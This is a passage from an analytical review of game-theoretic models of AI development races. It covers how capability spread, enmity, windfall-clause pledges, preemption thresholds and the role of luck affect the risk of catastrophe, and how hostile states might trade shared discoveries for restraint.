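µ measures how much the teams' capabilities can differ, compared with the one point that a team loses from its score by taking full precautions. That point equals the whole difference between the best and worst possible teams when µ = 1, but only a tenth of it when µ = 10. µ doesn't measure the general level of talent in the field, because only differences in score decide the race. If every team became 10 points more capable, none would change its level of safety.

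The model represents the trade-off between safety and speed by taking one point off a team's score for full safety. If full safety took off k points instead, dividing every score by k would leave the same team in front, so the race would be the same as one with µ/k in place of µ. With five teams, no information, e = 1 and µ = 1, the risk is 80%. If full safety took off only half a point, the risk would fall to 60%, and at a fifth of a point it would fall to zero.

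In this case, making safety less of a disadvantage in the race therefore helps as much as reducing enmity, and it doesn't require teams to trust each other. Armstrong and colleagues are not hopeful about changing µ, because they think the technology mostly determines it. But they suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks gives a team little advantage.

In comments reproduced in *Superintelligence 28*, Miles Brundage doubts that safety and capability trade off so neatly. Customers may reward careful companies, and AI that works closely with people over long periods may need to be safe to be useful. If precautions raised a team's score, every team would choose full safety out of self-interest, and there would be nothing for the model to explain. His objection is a good one for faults that users notice, but it has less force for the kind of disaster the model is about,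 in which a fault stays hidden until the system is very powerful.

In the no-information case, µ also represents luck, because a capability that nobody can observe affects the teams' decisions exactly as luck would. A high µ could therefore mean that safety precautions slow a team only a little, that the teams are very unequal, or that the contest is unpredictable. These situations call for different responses, but the formula µ/(en) doesn't distinguish between them.

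Sharing research can unintentionally lower µ. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argues that if everyone has the same algorithms or even the same source code, developers will differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them will then be near the front, and the leader will have less room for safety measures that take time or reduce performance. If making an AI controllable takes six months of work after the rest of the system is finished, a leader who is a year ahead can do that work and still finish first, but one who is only a month ahead would have to let a possibly less careful rival go first.

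In the model, this kind of openness narrows the spread of capability and adds teams. With two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 and public information, the risk is 42%. Halving µ raises the risk to 67%, and then adding three more teams raises it to 83%.

### Enmity as a prize spread

The name "enmity" suggests hatred, but the mathematics contains only the gap between winning and losing. A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − e if a rival does, so the prize spread is e. For payoffs on any other scale,

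e = (value of winning − value of losing) / (value of winning − value of a disaster).

Suppose that in two pairs of companies, the winner gets 100 and both companies get nothing after a disaster. In one pair, the loser receives 40 and doesn't care whether its rival succeeds. In the other, the loser receives 60 but dislikes its rival's success as much as losing 20. Both pairs have e = 0.6, and the model gives them the same safety levels and the same risk. An observer who saw only how careful the companies were could not tell how much of e came from the gap between the prizes and how much from hostility.

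Later papers interpret the enmity parameter, e, in different ways. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* suggests that e may be low because the first-mover advantage is weak, or because a disaster would damage a wider economy that the firms care about. It models a donation by the winner as a reduction in e. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe enmity as the opportunity cost of losing the race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a single "winner's advantage" that covers hostility, spill-over benefits to the loser and how quickly a win brings military power.

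Armstrong and colleagues' proposals for reducing enmity also mix two kinds of remedy. Building trust and agreeing on common aims would change how teams feel about a rival's success, while sharing technology and merging into joint projects would change what the loser gets. "Friendly teams make friendly AIs," they write, but in this model teams that dislike each other could do just as well with a good contract. Which kind of remedy is better depends on what makes e high in a particular race, and finding that out requires evidence about the teams.

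The formula also includes the value of a disaster, so a race can be winner-take-all without having e = 1. A company that gets 100 for winning and 0 for losing has e = 1 only if a disaster is no worse for it than losing. If its owners would count a disaster as a further loss of 100, e is 0.5. With five such companies, no information and µ = 1, the risk is 60% instead of 80%, although the prize hasn't changed. The owners would have to count a disaster as a loss of 400 to bring the risk to zero.

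### Testing the other assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues end the abstract of the 2016 journal version by saying that their results point the way to safer development if those results hold in more realistic models. The 2013 abstract lacks this condition. Some of the assumptions matter much more than others.

Armstrong and colleagues limit enmity, e, to at most 1, which excludes only teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. In their model, a disaster is worse than defeat whenever e is below 1, although Roussel and colleagues present that possibility as something their own model adds. If a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, the payoffs are equivalent to those of the original model with e = W/(1 + C). Roussel and colleagues make a more important change by allowing only two choices, pausing or racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe, so that states can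 face a coordination game.

**Equal enmity.** With public information and two teams, the leader's own enmity doesn't affect its level of safety. That level is limited by the point at which the second team would try to overtake, which depends on the second team's enmity. Suppose the gap is 0.3. If the rival's enmity is 1, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.3, even if it would be perfectly happy to see the rival succeed. If the rival's enmity is 0.2, the leader can take full precautions, even if its own enmity is 1. A leading company that wants to slow down safely should therefore worry less about its own ambition than about how its closest rival would feel about coming second.

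Each team picks its safety level once, so it can't respond when a rival cuts corners or become more careful when its own system begins to look dangerous. The model has no time in it, so the ratchet only illustrates how teams might reach the equilibrium. Assuming a single choice probably makes the race look worse than it needs to be. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms repeatedly decide whether to race or pause, and they can sometimes sustain a joint pause. A higher hazard and faster progress in safety research both make this easier.

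In the model, only the winner's safety precautions affect the risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues argue that if a careless team caused a disaster before anyone else finished, it would by definition have been the first to build the AI. This assumption is reasonable if only a finished system is dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider races in which tests along the way are also dangerous, so the loser's precautions affect the risk too. Their example of a race that proceeds by tests is the space race, in which the United States failed to launch a satellite in December 1957 and succeeded two months later.

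In their version, overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's level and the loser's. Each team then has less reason to be careful, because part of its effort only makes a rival's victory safer, and a hostile team places little value on that. With two teams, no information, µ = 1, e = 1 and no luck in the contest, giving both teams' precautions equal weight halves the safety level each chooses, from 0.5 to 0.25, and raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 75%. The weighted average would also cause a problem in the public-information case, because the second team is less careful than the leader whenever e is above zero and takes no precautions at all at e = 1. This is harmless in the original model only because the second team never builds an AI.

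## Models in which the winner gives up part of the prize

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, lower enmity makes a race safer. Teams could lower it by promising, before anyone knows who will win, that the winner will give away part of the prize.

### The windfall clause

The best-known promise of this kind is the windfall clause, a commitment by AI developers to give away a set share of any extremely large profits. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose it as a binding contract that firms would join voluntarily. They were concerned less with safety than with spreading the gains from AI in case it put many people out of work or made a few shareholders extraordinarily rich.

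What a firm owes depends on its yearly profits as a share of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the idea with four brackets, which work like those of an income tax:

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Part of the profits in this bracket that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
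| Above 10% | 50% |

A firm whose profits equalled 2% of gross world product would give away about a tenth of them. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of gross world product, so it would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history whose profits would have reached the third bracket.

Because a windfall is unlikely, signing early is cheap. In a shorter conference paper, also called *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagine a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If that happened, it would owe $488 billion a year. They put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year. (Discounting from 2060 to 2019 at their rate of 10% a year gives roughly $1 billion, which is still little for a large technology company.)

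### What a pledge does to enmity

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack add a windfall clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model. As in the original, a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a loser, where e is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The winner now gives a share τ of the prize to good causes. The donation enmity, e_wc, measures how little the teams value these donations, from 0 (as good as winning the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

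If the winner's system is safe, the payoffs are:

- for the winner, (1 − τ) + τ(1 − e_wc), which is 1 − τe_wc;
- for a loser, (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − e_wc).

Both teams value the donation equally, so it drops out of the difference between them, which is (1 − τ)e. Enmity is this difference divided by the value of winning. The pledge therefore changes enmity from e to

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τe_wc).

Nothing else in the race changes, so the earlier formulas for risk still apply with the new enmity in place of e. Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, where µ is the spread of the teams' capabilities relative to what full safety costs them in the race. If the winner pledges half the prize to causes with a donation enmity of 0.2, enmity falls to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to 10% if no team knows any capability, and from 67% to 45% if every capability is public. Other pledges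 to the same causes give:

| Pledge | New enmity | Risk, no information | Risk, public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 25% | 0.79 | 37% | 58% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 10% | 45% |
| 75% | 0.29 | 0% | 27% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The choice of causes matters as much as the size of the pledge, because the pledge makes the race safer only if the loser values what the winner gives away. If the teams think the donations are worthless (e_wc = 1), enmity doesn't change. Giving away half the prize then makes winning less attractive, but it also leaves the winner with less to lose in a disaster, and the two effects cancel exactly.

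A forum post, *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, objects that the winner's management would probably choose which causes receive the pledged money. Suppose a chief executive owns a tenth of a firm that has pledged half its profits. The clause cuts the executive's own share of the profits from 10% to 5%, but lets the executive decide where another 50% goes. Somebody with strong political interests might well prefer that. Rival executives may also dread seeing the money go to the winner's causes.

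In the model, this means each team has a low donation enmity towards its own causes and a high one towards its rival's. Two teams with enmity e = 0.5 and µ = 1 run no risk when neither knows either team's capability. If this clause has each team pledge half the prize to causes that it values as much as its own money but that its rival finds 90% as bad as a disaster, enmity rises to 0.7 and the risk rises from zero to 29%.

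The post suggests that firms fix the beneficiaries in advance and, ideally, all name the same ones. O'Keefe and colleagues' design partly does this, since a separate body would receive and distribute the money. But whether the clause reassures rivals would then depend on who controls that body.

### When firms gain by signing

Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed, an arrangement economists call an assurance contract. A firm therefore need not fear being the only one bound, and has only to compare everyone signing with nobody signing.

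In the example with a 50% pledge and no information, each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.59. The winner gives up a tenth of the value of its victory, but the prize is much more likely to survive, and the loser gets something it cares about.

A pledge of the whole prize shows how bad a bargain firms might accept. It takes away every reason to race, so all the teams choose full safety and each gets 1 − e_wc for certain. They gain if this is more than they would expect from racing. With public information, the limits are:

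| Race | Expected payoff without a clause | Highest donation enmity at which all gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. In the last row, they would give the whole prize to causes they consider almost as bad as a disaster, because they expect to gain so little from racing.

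Bova and colleagues also consider a late clause, which firms negotiate once they know who is ahead. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of a rival with e = 1, which limits it to a safety level of 0.3. If both sign a clause that gives about 74% of the prize to causes with a donation enmity of 0.2, the leader can take full precautions, and its expected payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.85. A leader already far enough ahead to be fully safe has nothing to gain and would refuse.

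O'Keefe and colleagues expect firms to become less willing to pledge part of a windfall as it starts to look likely, because the pledge becomes more expensive. Bova and colleagues find that knowing who is ahead often makes firms more willing. The two groups differ on what a firm gets in return. For O'Keefe and colleagues, it is goodwill from customers, employees and governments, which can begin as soon as the firm signs. In Bova and colleagues' model, it is a lower chance of disaster, which is worth most when the race is close.

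The legal argument for signing early also depends on the clause's low expected cost. American directors must act in their company's interests, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court would accept the clause because that cost is small when the firm signs. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay at the time and were later worth billions. A firm on the verge of a windfall would need a different argument, perhaps that the clause protects its shareholders from a disaster.

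### Deploying first at an expected loss

Firms in Bova and colleagues' model choose how careful to be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025, revised May 2026) studies a later decision, made when two rivals each have a system they could deploy at any moment.

Let V be the value of a system that works safely, p the chance that it does, D the cost of a disaster to each rival, and I an investment that only the first to deploy has to make. The first to deploy is the leader. The other, the follower, receives a share S of the value. Their expected payoffs are:

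- for the leader, (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I;
- for the follower, SpV − (1 − p)D.

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − p)D, is the same in both lines. A rival that is deciding whether to go first or second therefore gains nothing by counting it, and the term cancels. Going first is better whenever V is above

I/((1 − 2S)p),

which Tan calls the preemption threshold. It doesn't contain D, so a worse disaster doesn't make either rival more patient. This holds if each rival expects the other to deploy anyway, with a system that is exactly as dangerous as its own. It fails when the two systems differ in safety, as the discussion of alignment difficulty below explains.

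Going first can be better than going second and still be a bad bargain. The leader expects to gain something only if V is above the survival threshold,

(I + (1 − p)D)/((1 − S)p).

In a winner-take-all race (S = 0) with I = 1, p = 0.8 and D = 10, the preemption threshold is 1.25 and the survival threshold is 3.75. If V is 2, the leader expects to lose 1.4 and the follower expects to lose 2. Both would lose nothing if neither deployed, but each would rather lose 1.4 by leading than 2 by following. Tan calls the range between the thresholds the "suicide region". Doubling D to 20 raises its upper end to 6.25 and leaves its lower end at 1.25, so greater danger widens the range in which rivals deploy at a loss.

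This seems to contradict Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model, in which a large enough shared loss can keep both countries at a slow pace. Tan attributes the difference to timing. The two countries are deciding whether to start racing, and each can hope that the other will hold back. Tan's rivals are already racing, and each assumes that the other will go ahead.

Tan's thresholds also leave out some of the benefit of waiting. In the full set-up, p rises with time spent on safety research, but the thresholds are based on payoffs at a single moment, with p fixed. A rival would have another reason to wait if it expected its system to become much safer within a few months and was confident that it had that long.

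### How large must the second prize be?

If the follower receives enough, the two thresholds meet and the region closes. At the value of V where they meet, the leader does exactly as well as the follower, and both expect zero. That gives two equations:

SpV = (1 − p)D,

(1 − S)pV = I + (1 − p)D.

Adding them gives pV = I + 2(1 − p)D. Dividing the first equation by this total gives the share that closes the region:

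S* = (1 − p)D/(I + 2(1 − p)D).

With I = 1, p = 0.8 and D = 10, this is 2/5, or 40%. Tan derives the same formula differently, by setting the preemption threshold equal to the value at which deployment starts to benefit the two rivals jointly. The two methods give the same result because when each rival's payoff is zero, their combined payoff is also zero.

Smaller shares do less than one might expect:

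| Follower's share | Going first beats going second when V is above | Leader expects a gain when V is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 20% | 2.08 | 4.69 |
| 30% | 3.13 | 5.36 |
| 40% | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 50% | Never | 7.50 |

Sharing the prize makes rivals wait for a higher V before they deploy, but it also reduces what the leader keeps, so the leader needs a higher V to break even. The region is slightly wider at a 20% share than with no sharing, and it starts to shrink noticeably only as the share approaches 40%. A modest second prize therefore delays deployment without making it a good bet, unless the rivals use the delay to make their systems safer.

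The share needed also depends on the danger. If D is 100 instead of 10, the share rises to 49%, and if p is 0.99 instead of 0.8, it falls to 8%. The share needed never reaches half. At exactly half, the follower gets as much as the leader without paying for the investment, so nobody wants to go first, however valuable or safe the system is. Denicolò and Franzoni criticize shared prizes in patent races for creating this kind of waiting game. Tan would still rather set the share too high than too low, because nobody knows p or D, and a delay does less harm than a catastrophe.

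Tan suggests using a windfall clause to provide the follower's share, but O'Keefe and colleagues' clause gives the money to public causes instead of to the rival. A payment from leader to follower narrows the gap between them by lowering the leader's payoff and raising the follower's. A donation narrows it less, and even if both rivals value the donation as much as their own money, closing the region in the example takes 67% of the prize instead of 40%.

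The illustrative brackets fall well short of this. A firm would give away 40% of its total profits only if those profits equaled about a third of gross world product, and it could never give away more than 47%. The proposal was designed to fund job retraining and reduce inequality, so this isn't a fault, but a clause meant to slow a race would need steeper brackets.

Tan also considers a penalty that falls only on the leader, which would not cancel out. The penalty would have to be 2D, or 20 times the investment in the example, to make the leader wait as long as is best for the two rivals jointly. Tan accepts that no company or state could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but notes that a smaller penalty would still raise the preemption threshold.

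Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, tries to close the same region by raising p. A voluntary intermediary would arrange deals in which AI companies share computing power and data, tax each deal, and spend the money on alignment research. Kapelko shows that the region is empty once (1 − p)D is no greater than IS/(1 − 2S). If the follower's share is 10%, p has to rise from 0.8 to about 0.99. If the share is zero, only perfect safety is enough. The plan needs no payment from an all-powerful winner, but the deals speed up the race. If too much of the funded research also makes AI more capable, arranging more deals doesn't help.

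### Would the winner pay?

Bova and colleagues argue that firms would have little reason to abandon the clause midway through a race. After the race, however, the winner can gain by breaking its promise. If its system works, it gets 1 − τe_wc if it pays and 1 if it doesn't. With a 50% pledge and a donation enmity of 0.2, it gains only 0.1 by not paying, because it values the causes nearly as much as the money. A winner that didn't value the causes at all would gain 0.5. Choosing causes that the signatories value therefore makes the promise easier to believe as well as more effective.

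The promise can reduce the risk even if the teams doubt that the winner will pay. If they think there is a 50% chance of payment, a 50% pledge has the same effect as a 25% pledge they are sure will be paid. In the example without information, the risk is 50% with no clause, 37% with the doubted 50% pledge, and 10% if everyone is sure the 50% pledge will be paid.

O'Keefe and colleagues take the problem seriously. A firm that owed money under the clause would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It could look for loopholes, outspend anyone who sued it, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest several defences:

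- choosing courts with wide reach and a good record of enforcement;
- making the firm pay the legal fees of the body that distributes the money;
- giving that body a stake in the firm;
- giving it access to any AI that would help the firm in court.

They address ordinary evasion more fully. The contract can cover subsidiaries, so a firm couldn't avoid paying by moving profits to one of them. Paying the money to shareholders first would break the law, because a company can pay dividends only out of what remains after its debts. If the firm sold the AI to one that hasn't signed, the clause would also apply to the profits from the sale.

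A law student's forum post, *the windfall clause has a remedies problem*, warns that a developer found in breach of the clause could argue for paying damages instead of doing what it promised. The post recommends stating in the contract that performance is the main remedy. It also suggests promising a special class of shares instead of cash, since courts are more willing to enforce a promise of something the other side can't buy elsewhere.

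None of this helps if no court has power over the winner, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause can't secure the rule of law by itself. This is an especially serious problem for Tan's remedy, because Tan sets the follower's share near zero on the grounds that the first to deploy would dominate its rival militarily, politically and economically. A winner that strong could also ignore a treaty requiring it to share. The promise is much more credible if AI brings great wealth but courts and governments keep their authority, though in that case the loser would probably have received something anyway.

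States may have no court to appeal to. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, considers firm commitments to share benefits probably infeasible for technical reasons and proposes softer ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" its adversaries after gaining a decisive advantage from AI. It finds this hard if the adversaries are very confident that the United States would both gain such an advantage and use it against them. If they are unsure, which it considers more realistic, partial reassurance could be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war.

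A tax might be easier to enforce than a contract, since states have more power over companies than charities do. O'Keefe and colleagues see many advantages in a tax and would let a well-designed global one replace the clause. But a national tax mostly benefits the citizens of one country, so it could narrow the gap between two American companies without narrowing the gap between the United States and China.

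### Rivals that do not sign

An assurance contract protects signatories from being bound alone, but one refusal can block the whole clause. A clause could instead bind each firm as soon as it signs. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that investors would then prefer firms that can keep all their profits, so the more public-spirited firms would fall behind.

Bova and colleagues rule out a lone signatory by assumption, but their payoffs are enough to work out what would happen. Suppose only one of two teams pledges half the prize, with µ = 1, e = 1, a donation enmity of 0.2 and no information. The other team now gets 0.4 if the signatory wins safely, so its enmity falls from 1 to 0.6. The signatory still gets nothing if it loses, so its own enmity stays at 1. Solving for the equilibrium gives:

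| Who signs | Risk of disaster | Signatory expects | Non-signatory expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | – | 0.25 |
| One | 34% | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Both | 10% | 0.59 | – |

If only one team signs the clause, its rival becomes more careful, and the signatory benefits. The signatory also wins more often, about 58% of the time, because it is still the less careful team. The non-signatory does better than the signatory, but it would do better still if it signed too. At least with these numbers, the clause still helps when one team refuses to sign, but less than when both sign.

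With public information, only the leader's pledge can raise the leader's safety level, because the rival's enmity limits how careful the leader can be. A leader that is 0.3 ahead and makes the same pledge alone can raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.5 and its expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.45.

These results leave out investors because the model treats a team's capability as given. A clause that cost the signatory much of its funding could easily cancel the benefit. O'Keefe and colleagues propose paying the donations in shares instead of cash. The firm could then raise money by selling new shares that gave investors a claim on the windfall ahead of the charities. They admit that this may not solve the problem, and that the clause might not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably created perverse incentives.

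### Would a smaller prize weaken useful work?

In a Tullock contest, halving the prize spread halves what each player spends. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause might reduce incentives to innovate but expect the effect to be small. The clause applies only to profits that a firm is very unlikely to earn, and even in the highest bracket the firm keeps half of each extra dollar. They add that some loss of incentive might be acceptable, because innovation can harm people who have no say in it and because the public has already paid for much of the underlying research and education.

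The first of these replies weakens the argument that the clause would make a race safer. If the windfall is too remote to affect how hard a firm works, it is probably too remote to affect how much the firm skimps on safety. If firms do race for the windfall, a pledge large enough to ease the race will also reduce what they spend on development. Someone who wants a slower race may welcome that, as long as the cuts don't fall on safety.

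Giving up part of the prize could lead a firm to cut safety measures if precautions cost money as well as slowing the firm down. Suppose a firm stands to gain 100 from a safe victory, and a test costing 3 would lower the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points. The test saves 5 on average, so the firm runs it. If the firm has to give half the prize to causes it considers worthless, the test saves only 2.5 and the firm skips it. If the causes have a donation enmity of 0.2, the firm values the donated half at 40, so a safe victory is still worth 90. The test then saves 4.5, and the firm runs it.

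## How much a small lead decides, and races between hostile states

A windfall clause makes a race safer by reducing what a team gains from winning. Luck can also make a race safer, even if the winner keeps everything, because a team has little reason to cut safety when doing so barely improves its chances of winning. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman left luck out of their model. Emery-Xu and colleagues include it and find that it affects both how dangerous a race is and whether rivals should know about each other's progress.

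### How luck restrains a race

The rest of their model is the same, with two states in place of teams. As before, µ is the spread of capabilities, e is enmity, and a state's performance is its capability minus its level of safety. If a state's performance is d higher than its rival's, it wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−md)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. The Tullock formula compares the players' spending as a ratio, but this one depends only on the difference in performance. When m is 2, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins 55% of the time. When m is 10, it wins 73% of the time, and as m grows without limit it becomes certain to win.

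Take two states that know they are equally capable, and suppose both choose safety s. If one lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Each extra win is worth es more to it than a rival's win, so its expected gain is mesε/4. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/2. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so

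s = 2/(me),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1.

With e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and the race is winner-take-all in the strongest sense. Even so, the risk of disaster is zero when m is 2. It is 60% when m is 5 and 80% when m is 10, although the prize is the same in all three races.

Only the product of decisiveness (m) and enmity (e) matters here, so halving either has the same effect. A race with m = 10 and e = 0.2 is as safe as one with m = 2 and e = 1. Sharing the prize between equal rivals is therefore most useful when a small lead counts for a lot. If luck mostly decides the winner, the rivals may already be fully careful without sharing.

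Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states know only their own capability or nobody's, risk always rises with decisiveness, unless the risk is zero. When all capabilities are public, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than one decided almost entirely by luck. Roussel and colleagues similarly find that more uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which pausing is rational.

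Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when researchers have to search a wide space of ideas, and high when a new technology refines an old one. By that reasoning, an AI race that depends on building larger versions of known systems would be more decisive than one that depends on finding a new idea.

Their historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. Its spending then rose sharply, and in 1945 it went ahead with the first test even though some physicists still worried that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the United States also entered the Second World War in December 1941, which would have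 made it less cautious whatever the physicists knew.

### When should rivals know each other's capabilities?

If capabilities are public, two states may discover that they are nearly equal, in which case a small cut in safety could decide the race. Or they may discover that they are far apart, in which case the leader can afford to be careful. Solving the model for e = 1 shows how large these two effects are:

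| Leader's advantage in capability | Risk at m = 2 | Risk at m = 5 | Risk at m = 10 | Risk with no luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 55% | 71% | 70% |
| 1 | 8% | 17% | 18% | 0% |

Luck reduces the danger most when the states are close. When one is far ahead, a little luck makes the race more dangerous than none, because it gives a careless state that is behind some chance of winning. So the rule that decisive races are more dangerous has exceptions when capabilities are public.

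If each state knows only its own capability, weak states cause most of the risk, and making the outcome depend more on luck reduces that risk slowly. A weak state is usually well behind its rival, so a small change in decisiveness, m, hardly affects its chances of winning. Two states that know they are close respond much more strongly to such a change, because the benefit of a small cut in safety near a tie is proportional to m.

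As a result, public information is riskier than private information in very decisive races and safer in the rest. In an example with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information becomes riskier once m rises above 6. At m = 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65% of the time. Secrecy isn't always much safer above that level. With no luck at all, the formulas from the 2013 model give a risk of about 49% whether information is public or private.

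Part of Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 result still holds when luck is added. States that know nobody's capability, including their own, are always at least as safe as states that know only their own. In the same example, the states that know nobody's capability face a risk of 20% with no luck and about 1% at m = 5. But the 2013 finding that openness can be more dangerous than private knowledge depends on assuming that the better performer always wins.

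Stafford and Trager (2022) also object to the 2013 result in *The IAEA Solution*. Information does harm in that model because each state knows exactly what it must do to outdo the other, and doing slightly more wins everything. But Stafford and Trager argue that nobody yet knows what steps lead to transformative AI, their term for a breakthrough that changes the whole strategic situation. Their argument weakens as those steps become clearer.

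A model with a single decision also leaves out one of the main uses of information, checking whether a rival is keeping a promise. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can respond to each other over time, and hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain.

The missile race of the 1950s shows that the kind of secrecy between rivals matters. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but he did not show the missiles. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a laggard taking risks under private information, but the United States was the leader and had been misled. In their model, states may not know whether a rival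 is ahead, but they are never wrong about how likely that is. The case is better evidence against boasts that nobody can check than for or against secrecy in general.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider states that differ in how much they mind a disaster. A state that minds less is more careless, and its rival becomes less careful in response. They expect autocracies to be more careless because research on war finds that democracies take more care to avoid casualties, but they have no direct evidence from technology races.

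### When does the laggard gamble?

States in these models choose a level of safety once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), states can instead wait while they learn how to make the technology safer.

Two states each have one of three levels of knowledge, and each has some chance of moving up a level in every period. A state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. The most powerful version it can build is also the most dangerous. A version one level below is safer because the state understands it better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, so e measures enmity on the same scale as before.

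If the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, the leader can deploy a weaker version of its AI that is as powerful as the laggard's best and much safer. The laggard can only deploy its best version or wait.

Two states tied at level 2 will both wait only if enmity, e, is low. If they wait until one masters the technology, each loses the race half the time, for an average loss of e/2. Let L be the chance that deploying the safer version settles the race in a given period, through either victory or disaster, and let r be its risk of disaster. A state that deploys it while the other waits avoids the average loss of e/2 with probability L, but takes on a risk r of disaster, which counts as a loss of 1. Waiting is stable only if r is at least Le/2.

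Stafford and colleagues illustrate the model with a best version that causes a disaster 11% of the time, a safer version that does so 1% of the time, and a 1% chance of moving up a level each period. The leader's most powerful version settles the race 25% of the time. Suppose its safer version and the laggard's best version each settle it 14% of the time. Solving the model then gives:

| Enmity | What the states do while one is ahead | Overall risk while one is ahead | Overall risk if the laggard catches up |
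|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Both wait | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | Both wait | 3% | 7% |
| 0.5 | Leader deploys the safer version, laggard waits | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | Leader deploys the safer version, laggard gambles | 41% | 7% |

At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard makes attempts that have an 11% chance of causing a disaster and only a 3% chance of winning, because it would otherwise almost certainly lose, and losing is nearly as bad as a disaster. The danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then deploy something equally powerful with a 1% risk of disaster.

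The laggard also gambles only if it has a realistic chance of winning. If the less powerful technology settled the race 11.5% of the time instead of 14%, with the same risks of disaster, the laggard's chance of victory would be 0.5% per attempt. It would wait even at an enmity of 0.9, and the overall risk while it was behind would be about 8%. Stafford and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions on the other risks, the gap is more dangerous than the tie only when enmity multiplied by L exceeds a threshold. Between very hostile states, danger is therefore low when the laggard is far behind, rises as it becomes capable enough to gamble, and falls once it catches up.

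This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that close rivals are dangerous when a small lead decides the race, but the two models make different assumptions about catching up. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, full safety reduces performance by the same amount however capable a state is. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard that catches up also learns how to get the same power more safely. A state that caught up by stealing a finished system or buying more chips might gain the power without that understanding, so its catching up would be much less reassuring.

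Roussel and colleagues also find conditions in which the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same tendency in its title. In that experiment, pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development.

Stafford and colleagues warn third countries against a general policy of helping the laggard catch up, or of helping the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up, because reducing enmity may work better. In their model, higher enmity never lowers the risk, but changing the size of the gap can either raise or lower it.

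Safety research can also increase the overall risk of disaster. In another of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, the leader and laggard both deploy their best versions at every stage if the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17%. If that risk is above about 20%, neither deploys anything while one is ahead, and both use the safer version if they draw level. If research lowers the risk of the best version from 25% to 16%, the overall risk of the race rises from about 4% to about 17%, because the states now use a version they had been avoiding. Further improvements reduce the overall risk, since the states are already deploying their best versions. Safety research is less likely to increase the overall risk between more hostile states, because they are more willing to deploy dangerous versions anyway.

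### Sharing discoveries in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager study a deal that could keep a laggard from racing. It resembles the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps provide that assistance and checks that the countries are not building bombs.

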